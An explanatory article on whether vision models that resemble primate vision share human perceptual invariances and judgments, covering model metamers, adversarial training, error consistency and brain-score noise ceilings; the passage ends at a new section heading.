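# Does matching human perceptual invariances help align AI judgments with human ones?

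## What it means for a model to share human invariances and judgments

Vision models are computer programs that take an image and return a judgment about it, such as a label ("cat" or "truck"), a description, or an estimate of how alike two images are. Engineers train them by adjusting millions of numbers until the program does well on a large set of example images. A trained model, like a person, responds to some changes in an image and not to others. For example, a person recognises a cat on the left or the right of the frame, in sun or in shade. A change that leaves a system's response the same is called an invariance of that system. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience want to know whether models that internally resemble primate vision have the same invariances as people and also make the same judgments.

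The answer matters to anyone who uses a model in place of a human viewer. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, note that vision models already caption charts, write text descriptions of images, and vet designs on people's behalf. Nobody can check all of those answers in advance. If human-like perception brought human-like judgment with it, engineers could measure how closely a model's perception resembles a person's to learn where to trust its judgments, even on untested kinds of images.

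### Visual cortex and vision models

In people and other primates, object recognition depends mainly on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Cells in V1 respond to simple features such as edges at a particular angle. According to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, responses in IT are selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background. Recognition needs both properties, because a system that responded the same way to every image would tolerate all these changes but couldn't tell one object from another.

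A convolutional neural network has a loosely similar layout. It processes the image in stages, each of which slides small filters across the previous stage's output. Early stages pick up local patterns, and later ones combine them over wider areas. Vision transformers, the main alternative, cut the image into patches and use self-attention, a calculation that updates each patch using information from all the others, starting at the first stage. In both designs, each stage produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which are the model's representation of the image at that stage.

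### Three separate links

People who hope that human-like perception will bring trustworthy judgment conflate three claims: that a model's representations resemble a brain's, that the model has the same invariances as a person, and that it gives the same answers as a person.

Resemblance between representations is usually called representational alignment, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. One way to measure it is to record how differently each system responds to the two images in every pair from a set, then correlate the two tables of differences. Another is neural predictivity, or how well a model's activations predict recorded brain responses to new images. Shared invariance is narrower and concerns whether changes that don't affect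 the model's response also don't affect the person's. Behavioural alignment compares only answers, including the wrong ones.

Evidence for one of these is not by itself evidence for the others. Muttenthaler and colleagues state that aligned representations are neither a prerequisite for aligned outputs nor a guarantee of them. Two systems can represent images alike in their early stages and then diverge, or work quite differently and agree on every answer. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort any list into the same order by different steps. Still, what a system represents early on constrains what it will learn to output, so Muttenthaler and colleagues regard representational alignment as one possible tool for aligning outputs.

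Measurements mostly support the caution. In *How aligned are different alignment metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) compared 80 models' scores on 69 measures of likeness to humans or primates and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. Some pairs of neural and behavioural scores correlated negatively. These results suggest that likeness to human vision has many dimensions only if the measures are sound, since faulty measures could produce the same pattern. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Among 162 models, those that relied more on dimensions that recur across models also better predicted activity in macaque IT (r = 0.74). The paper reports a similar link to people's odd-one-out choices, in which they pick the image least like the other two. Some of these properties probably do occur together,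 but researchers have to measure which ones, and in which models, case by case.

### Invariance as a set of images

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, give invariance an exact meaning. Write F_i(x) for the activations that an image x produces at stage i of a model. The model's invariances at that stage, starting from x, are the set

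{ x* : F_i(x*) = F_i(x) },

that is, every image x* that produces the same activations as x. The definition works equally well with the model's final scores for each category in place of F_i, or with its label alone.

The choice of stage matters because the sets grow at later stages. In a network that passes information only forwards, two images with identical activations at one stage have identical activations at every later stage, since the later stages receive no other input. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) observe in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that invariance therefore cannot decrease from one stage to the next. The set may contain little besides near-copies of x at an early stage, but it grows to include every image the model classifies as a cat by the time the model assigns a label.

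Nobody can record a person's brain responses in enough detail to work out the corresponding sets for human vision, so experimenters rely on what people report. They can ask which images a person cannot tell apart from x, and which images the person would put in the same category as x. The second set is much larger. Physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart are called metamers, a term from the study of colour. A model metamer is a synthesized input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural input at a chosen stage of the model.

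### Two directions of mismatch

A model can react to a change that people ignore. The best-known case is the adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image that someone computes in order to alter the model's answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define it for a classifier f and a correctly classified image x as an image x* that satisfies two conditions:

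f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. It usually limits either the largest change to any single pixel value (the L-infinity norm) or the overall distance between the two images, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes (the L2 norm). An L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets each pixel value change by at most four of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. The definition assumes that no change within the budget would alter the label a person gives.

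Adversarial training is the standard defence. Each training step searches for a perturbation within the budget that pushes the model away from the right label, then adjusts the model to give the right label despite the perturbation. The resulting model is called adversarially trained, or robust.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a model ignores a change that people notice. Jacobsen and colleagues showed that they could replace the recognisable content of almost any image without changing a network's output. In one demonstration, a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, gave exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 categories for a series of images with content from different categories. Feather and colleagues found a similar result with metamers, many of which people could not recognise at all.

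A model can pass a test for one mismatch and fail a test for the other. Robustness to imperceptible perturbations requires the model to give the same label to x and to every image a person cannot tell apart from x. The metamer test requires a person to give the same label to x and to every image with the same activations as x. A model that answers "cat" to everything passes the first test, because no perturbation changes its answer, but fails the second, because its metamers include every image. A model whose representation is a copy of the input passes the metamer test trivially, as Feather and colleagues note, but a classifier built on that copy could still change its label at the slightest perturbation.

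Fixing one problem can make the other worse. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change to an image that would make a person label it differently. A model trained to keep its label for changes up to a limit below ε* may still react to larger changes that people ignore. If the limit is above ε*, the model will keep the old label on an image that a person would relabel. No single limit avoids both errors, because distance in pixels does not track difference in meaning. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple is an L2 change of 19, and random noise spread over the picture can be exactly the same size.

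Their experiments used handwritten digits. Changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5 for human readers, while excessively invariant models kept labelling it a 3. One of the models they attacked was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label on 87% of test images under any change within an L-infinity budget of 0.4. The model agreed with people on 60% of images that an algorithm altered within that budget, and on 12% of images that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. The guarantee held, but it kept the model's label fixed even when a change altered the digit people saw.

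A budget of 0.4 is very large, two-fifths of the range from black to white, and researchers had trained models to withstand changes that large only on images of digits. Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training with the far smaller budgets used for photographs makes a model's metamers easier for people to recognise, so the trade-off does not apply everywhere. It remained in 2023, when *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* reported that no method yet improved resistance to invariance errors while preserving resistance to perturbations.

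### Agreement in judgment

One way to compare a model's judgments with people's is to test which cues each relies on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images with conflicting cues, such as the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. Shape bias is the share of answers that name the shape, among those that name either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 22.1%. Vision transformers rely less on texture than convolutional networks do, according to *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022).

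Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the reading of that experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, so the design may have pushed models towards texture and people towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the images into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. Under the same shuffling, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62%. So people do differ from the ResNet-50 with basic training, though the difference may have less to do with texture than the original name suggests.

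Shape bias is an average over many images, as accuracy is, and equal averages do not amount to agreement. Suppose two observers each label 100 images and each get 90 right. They may have missed the same ten images, or they may have missed twenty different ones between them. To tell these cases apart, Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency in their 2020 work, using a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

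κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the share their accuracies, p₁ and p₂, would produce if their errors were unrelated: p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and a κ of 1 means the observers err on exactly the same images.

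If a person is right on 90% of images and a model is right on 80%, we would expect both to be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of the images by chance and both to be wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, for an expected agreement of 0.74. If they actually agree on 0.80 of the images, then κ = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23. Out of 100 images, they share five errors, compared with the two expected by chance. The raw agreement of 80% is much higher than κ, but most of it comes from both observers being good at the task. If two observers are each right on 90 out of 100 images, κ is 1 if they miss the same ten images and about −0.11 if they have no errors in common.

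On images with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.331 between pairs of people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. κ depends only on whether each answer is right, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a model that calls it a truck count as agreeing.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes several limitations of κ. A gap in accuracy limits how high κ can be. In the example above, it would reach only 0.62 even if the model missed every image that the person missed. κ is 0 if exactly one observer is perfect and undefined if both are. Estimates of κ are also noisy, with a 95% confidence interval that still spans about 0.2 at 400 images, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in earlier work. When Klein and colleagues recalculated published results with confidence intervals, the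 general gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models did not.

People also disagree among themselves, so a κ of 1 is the wrong target. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given how much people, or neurons, vary. For error consistency, researchers commonly take it to be the average κ between pairs of people. Athreya and Malladi used this ceiling to test 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had already labelled. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people. Only four of those reached the ceiling, all commercial models with undisclosed internals, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The median error consistency of the other thirty was 78% of the ceiling.

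Athreya and Malladi argue that this shortfall is not an artefact, because κ can vary at a given accuracy. The cap that Klein and colleagues describe limits that variation, so a model that makes far fewer errors than people will lose some consistency for that reason alone. But the cap cannot explain all of the shortfall, since several of the models that fell short were as accurate as the four leaders. How closely models resembled people also depended on the task. Across silhouettes and three other tasks, which involved grouping colours and objects, the rankings of the 45 models correlated at between 0.15 and 0.62, so a model that makes human-like errors on silhouettes may still group colours quite differently from people.

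## Images a model cannot tell apart, shown to people

Shape bias and error consistency both depend on images that an experimenter picks in advance, so they can miss any invariance the experimenter did not think to test. Model metamers avoid this problem because the experimenter derives the images from the model, then asks people what they depict. If the model ignores only changes that people also ignore, people should name the object in the original photograph.

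*Metamers of Deep Networks Reveal Divergence From Human Perceptual Systems*, by Feather, Durango and McDermott, reports an early version of this test, in which people could not recognise many of the metamers. In their larger 2023 study, Feather and colleagues examined where in a network the mismatch arises, which kinds of training reduce it, and whether other measures of similarity to humans detect it.

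### How to make a metamer

Suppose the photograph shows an elephant. The experimenter passes it through a trained network and records the activations A at one stage. The next step is to pass an image of random noise through the same network and record its activations A′ at the same stage. The mismatch between the two is

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖,

the distance between the two lists of numbers, divided by the size of the first list. For every pixel in the noise image, the experimenter can calculate whether making it brighter or darker would reduce the mismatch. Gradient descent changes all the pixels slightly in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats. Engineers train networks with the same method, but training adjusts the network and leaves the images alone. Here the network stays fixed and the image changes.

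Feather and colleagues optimized each image for 24,000 steps, starting from noise so as not to favour any kind of object. They left out the constraints that people often add when visualizing networks to make images smoother or more natural, because these can hide how much a model's invariances differ from human ones.

A metamer's activations never match the photograph's exactly, so each metamer had to pass two checks. On three different measures, its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than those of any of a million random pairs of training images matched each other. The network also had to put both images in the same one of 16 categories. A close match at one stage of the network carries through to all later stages, but activations at earlier stages usually differ.

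The human experiment used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, chair and knife. About 20 people took part online in each comparison. They saw an image for 300 milliseconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. For each photograph, a participant saw either the original or one metamer. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. People in an earlier laboratory version got 89% of ordinary photographs right, and the online participants did at least as well.

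Classic metamer studies test whether people can tell two stimuli apart. Feather and colleagues instead asked people to categorise the images, because people can spot differences using parts of the visual system that have nothing to do with recognising objects. A network trained only to name objects does not need to keep all the detail that people can see, so people could tell its metamers apart even if it recognised objects exactly as they do. Categorising is the more lenient test, because anyone who cannot recognise the elephant in a photograph's metamer could certainly tell the two apart.

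### Recognition at late stages

The first experiment used five standard networks trained on ImageNet. At the time, they ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well models predict recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. People recognised metamers from early stages easily, since these looked much like the original photographs. People's accuracy fell with each later stage, nearly to chance at the last ones, while the networks classified the metamers as well as the photographs. Five more networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result.

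Many of the late-stage metamers look like noise. People's wrong answers had no reliable pattern, which suggests the images did not consistently resemble some other object. The synthesis had worked, since the model's activations for a metamer and its original photograph typically correlated at close to 1. The small differences in how well they matched did not predict which metamers people could recognise.

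One possible cause was training with labels, which people and animals mostly do without. Self-supervised networks learn from unlabelled images by adjusting themselves until different crops or versions of one photograph produce similar representations. Four such networks showed the same decline. Their training rewards invariance directly, so this result makes it harder to expect that a model's invariances will be human-like by default.

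Feather and colleagues also tested whether reliance on texture could explain the problem, using two networks trained on stylized images, which keep an object's shape but replace its texture with that of a painting. This training is known to raise shape bias, which brings a network closer to people on that measure, but it made the metamers no easier to recognise. Two networks trained to recognise spoken words also produced late-stage metamers that sounded like noise to listeners, so the problem isn't confined to vision.

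Metamers from all five adversarially trained vision models in the main comparison were easier for people to recognise than those from standard models. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect, so the benefit does not come simply from training on altered images. Favouring smooth images when synthesising metamers for a standard network helped a little, but less than adversarial training did.

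Even so, people recognised late-stage metamers from every model less well than photographs. Having people choose among 16 icons probably makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is, because a participant who can make out only something like a wing may still correctly choose the airplane.

Late-stage metamers from standard networks are hard to recognise because these networks ignore changes that destroy the object, not because the metamers differ too much from the photographs pixel by pixel. Some adversarially trained networks produced metamers that were visibly different from the original and still recognisable. People also tolerate large physical differences when they judge whole scenes. In *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026), people judged whether a generated scene was the same as the original. Similarity in meaning predicted their answers well, while similarity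 in pixels did not affect them.

### Do other measures detect the problem?

The experiment would be unnecessary if a more familiar measure tracked how recognisable a model's metamers are. Feather and colleagues compared the recognisability of final-stage metamers with several candidate measures, using rank correlation (ρ), which is 1 when two measures put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

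Across 26 vision models, resistance to adversarial perturbations correlated strongly with how recognisable a model's metamers were to people (ρ = 0.73). Most of that correlation arose because adversarially trained models scored higher on both measures than the other models did. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099). A sample of 25 could easily miss a modest relationship, so this result is better evidence against a strong link than against any link. Still, it suggests that something about adversarial training other than the robustness it produces makes metamers more recognisable.

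Two variants of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, show the same pattern. LowpassAlexNet blurs its activations before shrinking them, which prevents fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns, an error called aliasing. VOneAlexNet begins with a block modelled on V1, with fixed edge filters and added noise. Both resisted adversarial perturbations about equally well, and better than the ordinary AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers far more often than VOneAlexNet's, mainly at intermediate stages. Preventing aliasing therefore did more for shared invariance than copying one part of the visual system, although Feather and colleagues point out that biological vision seems to avoid aliasing too.

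A model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as line drawings and silhouettes, also did not predict how well people recognized its metamers. The correlations on two benchmarks were −0.16 and −0.17, and neither was significant. Networks trained on very large datasets do better on such images, but their metamers were no more recognizable to people.

The comparison with brain scores is the most direct evidence on whether brain-like representations bring human-like invariances. For each brain area (V1, V2, V4 and IT), Feather and colleagues took the stage of each model that best predicted it and correlated that stage's brain score with how recognisable its metamers were to people. The correlations for V4 and IT were modest, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Given the noise in the two measures, the correlation for IT could have been as high as about 0.92.

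I think there could still be a real but moderate link between brain scores and metamer recognisability. The 26 models had rather similar brain scores, which limits how strongly those scores could correlate with anything. In a parallel analysis of 17 hearing models, brain scores for a speech-selective region of human auditory cortex had a correlation of 0.58 with metamer recognisability, against a ceiling of 0.78, and this narrowly missed significance after correction. But a high brain score does not guarantee that a model shares human invariances, since networks at the top of the ranking had late-stage metamers that people could not recognise.

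### Invariances peculiar to one model

The metamers may be unrecognisable because any network that learns to label photographs ends up ignoring certain things that people use, or because each network has its own blind spots, caused by its particular design and training.

Feather and colleagues showed each model's metamers to all the other models to test whether the networks share a set of invariances that people lack. If the networks shared such a set, they should have recognised one another's metamers, but mostly they did not. Other networks generally failed on late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, just as people did. Across 219 stages of the vision models, people and other models largely recognised the same metamers, with a strong correlation. Metamers from adversarially trained models were easier for both people and other models to recognise. Adversarial training therefore seems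 to remove some of the invariances specific to a network. If it had added new ones, the network's metamers would have been harder for other networks to recognise.

Each network ignores some things that neither people nor other networks ignore, so the mismatch with people is not a single difference that all networks share. Researchers can therefore screen a new model by showing its metamers to other models before recruiting any people. Controversial stimuli, which are images synthesized so that two models confidently give them different labels, rely on the same kind of disagreement between models.

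If private invariances make these images hard to recognise, an image that matches a photograph in several networks at once should be easier to recognise. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this with sets of three or four networks. They ran ten steps of gradient descent on each network in turn, repeating the cycle for 40,000 steps in all. They then tested the images on about 25 networks that they hadn't used to make them.

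Other models still recognised metamers from the late stages of sets of convolutional networks. The paper gives an average accuracy of 42% for these metamers, while most earlier attempts had stayed below 20%. Sets of adversarially trained convolutional networks also did well, but sets of transformers did not. Metamers from sets of adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other models still tended to misclassify them.

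The improvement fits the 2023 explanation, but part of it may come simply from adding constraints. An image that must match in four networks has to be in all four metamer sets, and their overlap can't be larger than any one set. With fewer images to choose from, the result is likely to be closer to the original, whatever the networks have in common. The transformer results are more informative because extra constraints did not fix those metamers. Either transformers share invariances that most other networks lack, or the synthesis works less well on them.

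Lukas and colleagues did not test the images on people. They describe some as recognisable to humans based on their own inspection and the 2023 finding that models can stand in for human judges. Success with a set of networks also does not make any one of them safer to use. Each network still has the same invariances as before, so the 2023 conclusion about individual models stands.

Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, asked a similar question about models of the brain. An encoding model uses a network's activations for an image to predict how strongly small volumes of a person's visual cortex will respond in a brain scanner. They built 1,280 of these models from 80 networks, eight people and two visual areas, V1 and the human counterpart of V4. They then grouped the networks into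 15 families by their design and synthesized 9,000 images, each made to bring one family's predicted responses as close as possible to those for a photograph.

The study tested whether the other families' predictions also stayed the same, using a scale on which 0 means no change and 1 means a change as large as the average difference between two unrelated images. The average was 0.09 when the same family was tested on the image and 0.41 when a different family was. Models fitted to the same brain data can therefore differ considerably in which image changes they predict will leave the brain's response unchanged. The pattern was similar when models fitted to a different person were tested on the same images, with an average correlation of 0.87 with the original pattern.

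The effect was also asymmetric for some families. Images made from VGG, an older family of convolutional networks, left other families' predictions fairly intact, but images made from other families changed VGG's predictions. The reverse was true for MobileNet, a family of small networks designed for phones. Part of this asymmetry may come from the set-up, because families ranged from one model to fifteen, and using more models constrains the images more tightly.

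This work extends the 2023 result about private invariances to encoding models and offers a reason why a model with a high brain score can still have metamers that people tell apart. Fitting models to brain responses constrains their predictions for the images in the dataset, but their predictions can still differ for other images. Ono and colleagues state that their results concern the models' predictions and do not establish anything about measured brain responses or human perception. Their images also started from noise and did not look natural.

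### What the search can miss

A model that fails the metamer test cannot fully account for how people recognise objects. Passing is much weaker evidence, because a model that only copies its input also passes, so researchers also need to test whether the model can do the task.

A model may capture part of human perception even if people cannot recognise its metamers, because a representation can contribute to perception without being enough for recognition. For example, there is good evidence that people use statistics averaged over time when they listen to sound textures such as rain, but metamers of speech that match only those statistics are not recognisable as speech.

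Gradient descent finds one metamer out of a vast number and might not sample them evenly. This could distort comparisons between models. One network might seem better than another only because the search is less likely to find its worst metamers. Feather and colleagues know of no reason to think that this happened, but say they cannot fully exclude it. Even if sampling is uneven, an image that the model treats as an elephant but people cannot recognise still shows that the model has an invariance people lack, however unusual the image may be.

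*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS). It looks for images that are as far as possible from a reference image at a chosen stage of the network (the stretch) but keep the activation of one chosen unit nearly the same (the squeeze). In the main experiments, that unit was the output for a category, such as "cup". SnS needs no gradients. A separate network, trained on natural images, turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm makes 50 pictures, ranks them on both goals, and uses the best to produce the next batch, for up to 500 rounds.

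Twenty-five people saw the resulting images for 50 milliseconds each and chose among 12 categories. As in the 2023 study, they did better with images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with images from a standard one. A new finding was that depth affected the two networks differently. For the standard network, images stretched at a late stage were easier to recognise than images stretched in pixels or at a middle stage. For the adversarially trained network, recognition got worse as the stretching moved deeper, so its advantage over the standard network shrank.

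Tausani and colleagues also compared SnS images with metamers of the same photographs by having other networks classify both. The table gives the share of each that six networks with standard training classified correctly.

| Network that produced the images | Stage | Metamers | SnS images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Pixels | 99.9% | 39.7% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Middle | 93.9% | 47.6% |
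| Standard ResNet-50 | Late | 31.0% | 77.9% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Pixels | 99.8% | 84.3% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Middle | 99.7% | 72.2% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Late | 99.4% | 72.1% |

"Late" means different things in the two columns, so the third row doesn't show that the late stages of standard networks are more human-like than metamers suggest. A late-stage metamer matches the photograph at the late stage, while a late-stage SnS image differs from it there as much as possible and matches only at one output unit. Stretching at a late stage tends to change the viewpoint or add more objects of the same kind, which people tolerate. Stretching in pixels mostly changes brightness and contrast, and can leave little visible.

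The picture generator also affects the result. It learned from natural images, so it steers the search away from the noise-like images that gradient descent finds. Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided this kind of help. The 78% result shows that a standard network has some late-stage invariances that make sense to other observers, but the network may still have senseless ones as well.

The metamer synthesis may also not have worked properly on the standard network. That network's late-stage metamers were an average distance of 357 from their photographs, only slightly less than the 385 between two different photographs of the same category. A close match should bring the distance near zero, and for the robust network it was 8. If the synthesis did fail, the 31% is weak evidence about true metamers. The 2023 result does not depend on that figure, since its images had to pass a test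 of how well they matched.

The SnS results are less encouraging about robust networks than the metamer results. Other networks recognise the robust ResNet-50's metamers almost perfectly, but those metamers stay close to the original photographs. SnS finds images much further away that the ResNet-50 still treats as equivalent, and both people and other networks make more mistakes on them. The decline in recognisability with depth may depend on the type of adversarial training. It appeared in networks trained against perturbations limited by overall distance (L2). Images from a network trained with a limit on each pixel (L-infinity) stayed recognisable at every depth to other networks trained in the same way, though no people judged those images. The SnS results support the 2023 conclusion that adversarial training narrows the gap between human and model invariances without closing it, and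 suggest that metamers can understate the remaining gap.

### Do people have private invariances too?

Nobody can run gradient descent on a person, so the comparison has gone one way, with people judging images made from models.

This leaves open the possibility that each person's visual system also has invariances that other people don't share. An image synthesized to match a photograph of an elephant in one person's brain might then look like an elephant to that person and like noise to everyone else. In that case, private invariances would be a normal feature of anything that recognises objects, and the 2023 results would not reveal a difference between people and machines.

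Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and the removal of aliasing both reduced private invariances substantially, so a recognition system need not have so many. This is reasonable, but it shows only that such invariances are avoidable, not that human brains avoid them. That question matters less for deciding whether to trust a model's judgments than it does for neuroscience. Even if people have private invariances of their own, a standard network will still apply the label "elephant" to certain images in which almost no one can see an elephant.

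Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may also achieve invariance by representing what an object is and how it is turned along separate directions, then reading off the identity while ignoring the pose. Its answer would be invariant even though its representation was not. They also suggest that networks trained for a single task discard information that the brain keeps. If so, metamers might be more recognisable to people if they came from networks trained on several tasks at once, or from generative models, which learn how likely an image is given its category.

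*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses people's answers to help search for images they cannot tell apart. The method, multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, starts with a photograph and changes it step by step, using a person's answers to set the size of the next change. On each trial, participants saw the photograph and a changed version in random order, then one of the two again, and said which it was. Two correct answers in a row made the next change smaller, and one mistake made it larger. The size of the change settled around the point where people were right 71% of the time, which the study used as the boundary of what they could not tell apart.

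The directions of change still came from a model, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Kamao and colleagues recorded which of its filters tend to respond together, a measure that captures texture more than layout. They extracted the main patterns in how this measure varied across 1,000 natural images, and used three patterns from each of an early, a middle and a late layer. Eight people saw the images 4, 8 or 12 degrees away from where they were looking.

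People needed larger changes along the early-layer directions than along the middle or late ones to notice a difference. This held whether the experimenters measured the change in the model's units, by image contrast, or with three standard measures of image similarity. Any step along these directions changes the model's activations, so the larger the change people miss, the worse the model matches human perception. Kamao and colleagues conclude that this network's early layer is less aligned with human perception than its later layers.

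This result is compatible with the 2023 finding of a mismatch at late stages, because the two experiments measure different things. Metamers test whether people notice image changes that leave the model's response the same, while MAME tests whether people miss changes that alter it. An early layer can respond to fine detail that people cannot see in their peripheral vision and still keep almost everything they need to recognise an object. The tasks also differ, since participants in MAME compared appearances and did not name anything.

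MAME therefore does not change the 2023 conclusion. It also only partly answers the objection that human metamers cannot be found, because it measures the limits of human perception along nine patterns chosen with a model's help. It would miss any human invariance that those patterns don't involve, and eight participants are too few to show much about how such invariances vary between people.

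## What scores for predicting brain responses can and cannot show

Some of the networks whose metamers people could not recognise ranked near the top of Brain-Score. This is possible because a brain score measures only how well researchers can predict recorded brain activity from the network's activations, after fitting the prediction to part of that activity. In *Brain-Score*, Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018) express the broader hope that the networks most similar to the brain in function will also contain the mechanisms most like the brain's.

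### How researchers compute a score

*Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical procedure. Monkeys looked at 2,560 images for 100 milliseconds each. Every image showed one object pasted onto a random natural background. Electrodes recorded activity at 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT, and the researchers averaged each site's response over the window from 70 to 170 milliseconds. Studies of people mostly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. Each voxel contains a great many neurons, but the later steps are much the same.

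The researchers then run the same images through a network and save its activations at one stage. No unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron, so they look for a weighted sum of activations that reproduces the neuron's responses. Let X be a table of activations with one row per image and one column per unit, and let y be the list of the neuron's responses. Ridge regression, a common method, finds the weights w that minimise

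‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. Without this penalty, a network with more units than there are images could usually fit any set of responses perfectly, including the noise. Kubilius and colleagues used a related method, partial least squares, which condenses the activations into a small number of combinations, here 25, that vary along with the responses.

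A good fit is weak evidence by itself, so the test uses images left out of the fitting. Kubilius and colleagues fitted the weights on 90% of the images, predicted the responses to the other 10%, and repeated this ten times, holding out a different tenth each time. A site's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual responses, and an area's score is the median over its sites. For most networks, they reported the score of the stage that predicted the area best.

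Scores also depend on what the animals are doing during the recording. Fide, Muzellec and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Driven Recurrent Demands Reduce ANN Alignment with Primate IT*, recorded from IT in two monkeys that saw the same 1,320 images twice, once passively and once while telling objects apart. The 38 networks they tested predicted the responses slightly less well during the task, and the drop was larger late in the response. Yet the responses recorded during the task better predicted which images led to correct answers. Standard benchmarks use passive viewing, so networks score somewhat higher on them, but the activity being predicted is less closely tied to behaviour. Fide and colleagues consider the difference modest and still recommend passive recordings for large-scale comparisons.

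### Correcting for noise

A neuron's noise ceiling depends on how much its response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. To estimate the ceiling, researchers show each image several times and average the responses. If σ_s² is the variance of the true responses across images, and σ_n² is the variance of the noise on a single presentation, the average of n presentations has a reliability of

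R = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²/n).

R is the share of variance in the averaged responses that comes from the images. A perfect model's predictions would correlate with those averages at √R, which is the noise ceiling. Dividing a model's raw correlation r by the ceiling gives the corrected score:

r_corrected = r / √R.

Suppose a model's predictions correlate with a neuron's averaged responses at 0.45, and those responses have a reliability of 0.81. The ceiling is √0.81 = 0.9, so the corrected score is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.50. The model therefore accounts for 0.50² = 25% of the explainable variance.

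The usual way to estimate R is to split the presentations into two halves, average the responses in each half, and correlate the two averages. Each half is noisier than the full set because it contains fewer presentations. The Spearman–Brown formula, R = 2h / (1 + h), where h is the correlation between the halves, adjusts for this. If h is 0.68, the reliability R is about 0.81.

The highest correlation a model could reach is the square root of R, but it is easy to mistake R itself for that limit because R comes from a correlation. *How Much Variance Does Your Model Explain?* reports that this mistake is the most common reading of split-half ceilings in the literature. In the example, it would raise the corrected score from 0.50 to 0.56 and make the model look closer to complete.

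The estimate of R can also be too low. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for four common estimators and shows that they sometimes underestimate the true ceiling. The split-half method assumes that the true response is the same on every presentation. If it changes between sessions, or if researchers pool people whose brains are organised differently, the method counts some real signal as noise. When only a lower bound on the ceiling is available, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting a range from the raw score to the corrected one, which would be 0.45 to 0.50 in the example. For any one neuron, the correction divides every model's score by the same number, so errors in the ceiling matter less for ranking models than for claims about how much the best model leaves unexplained.

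### Brain-Score

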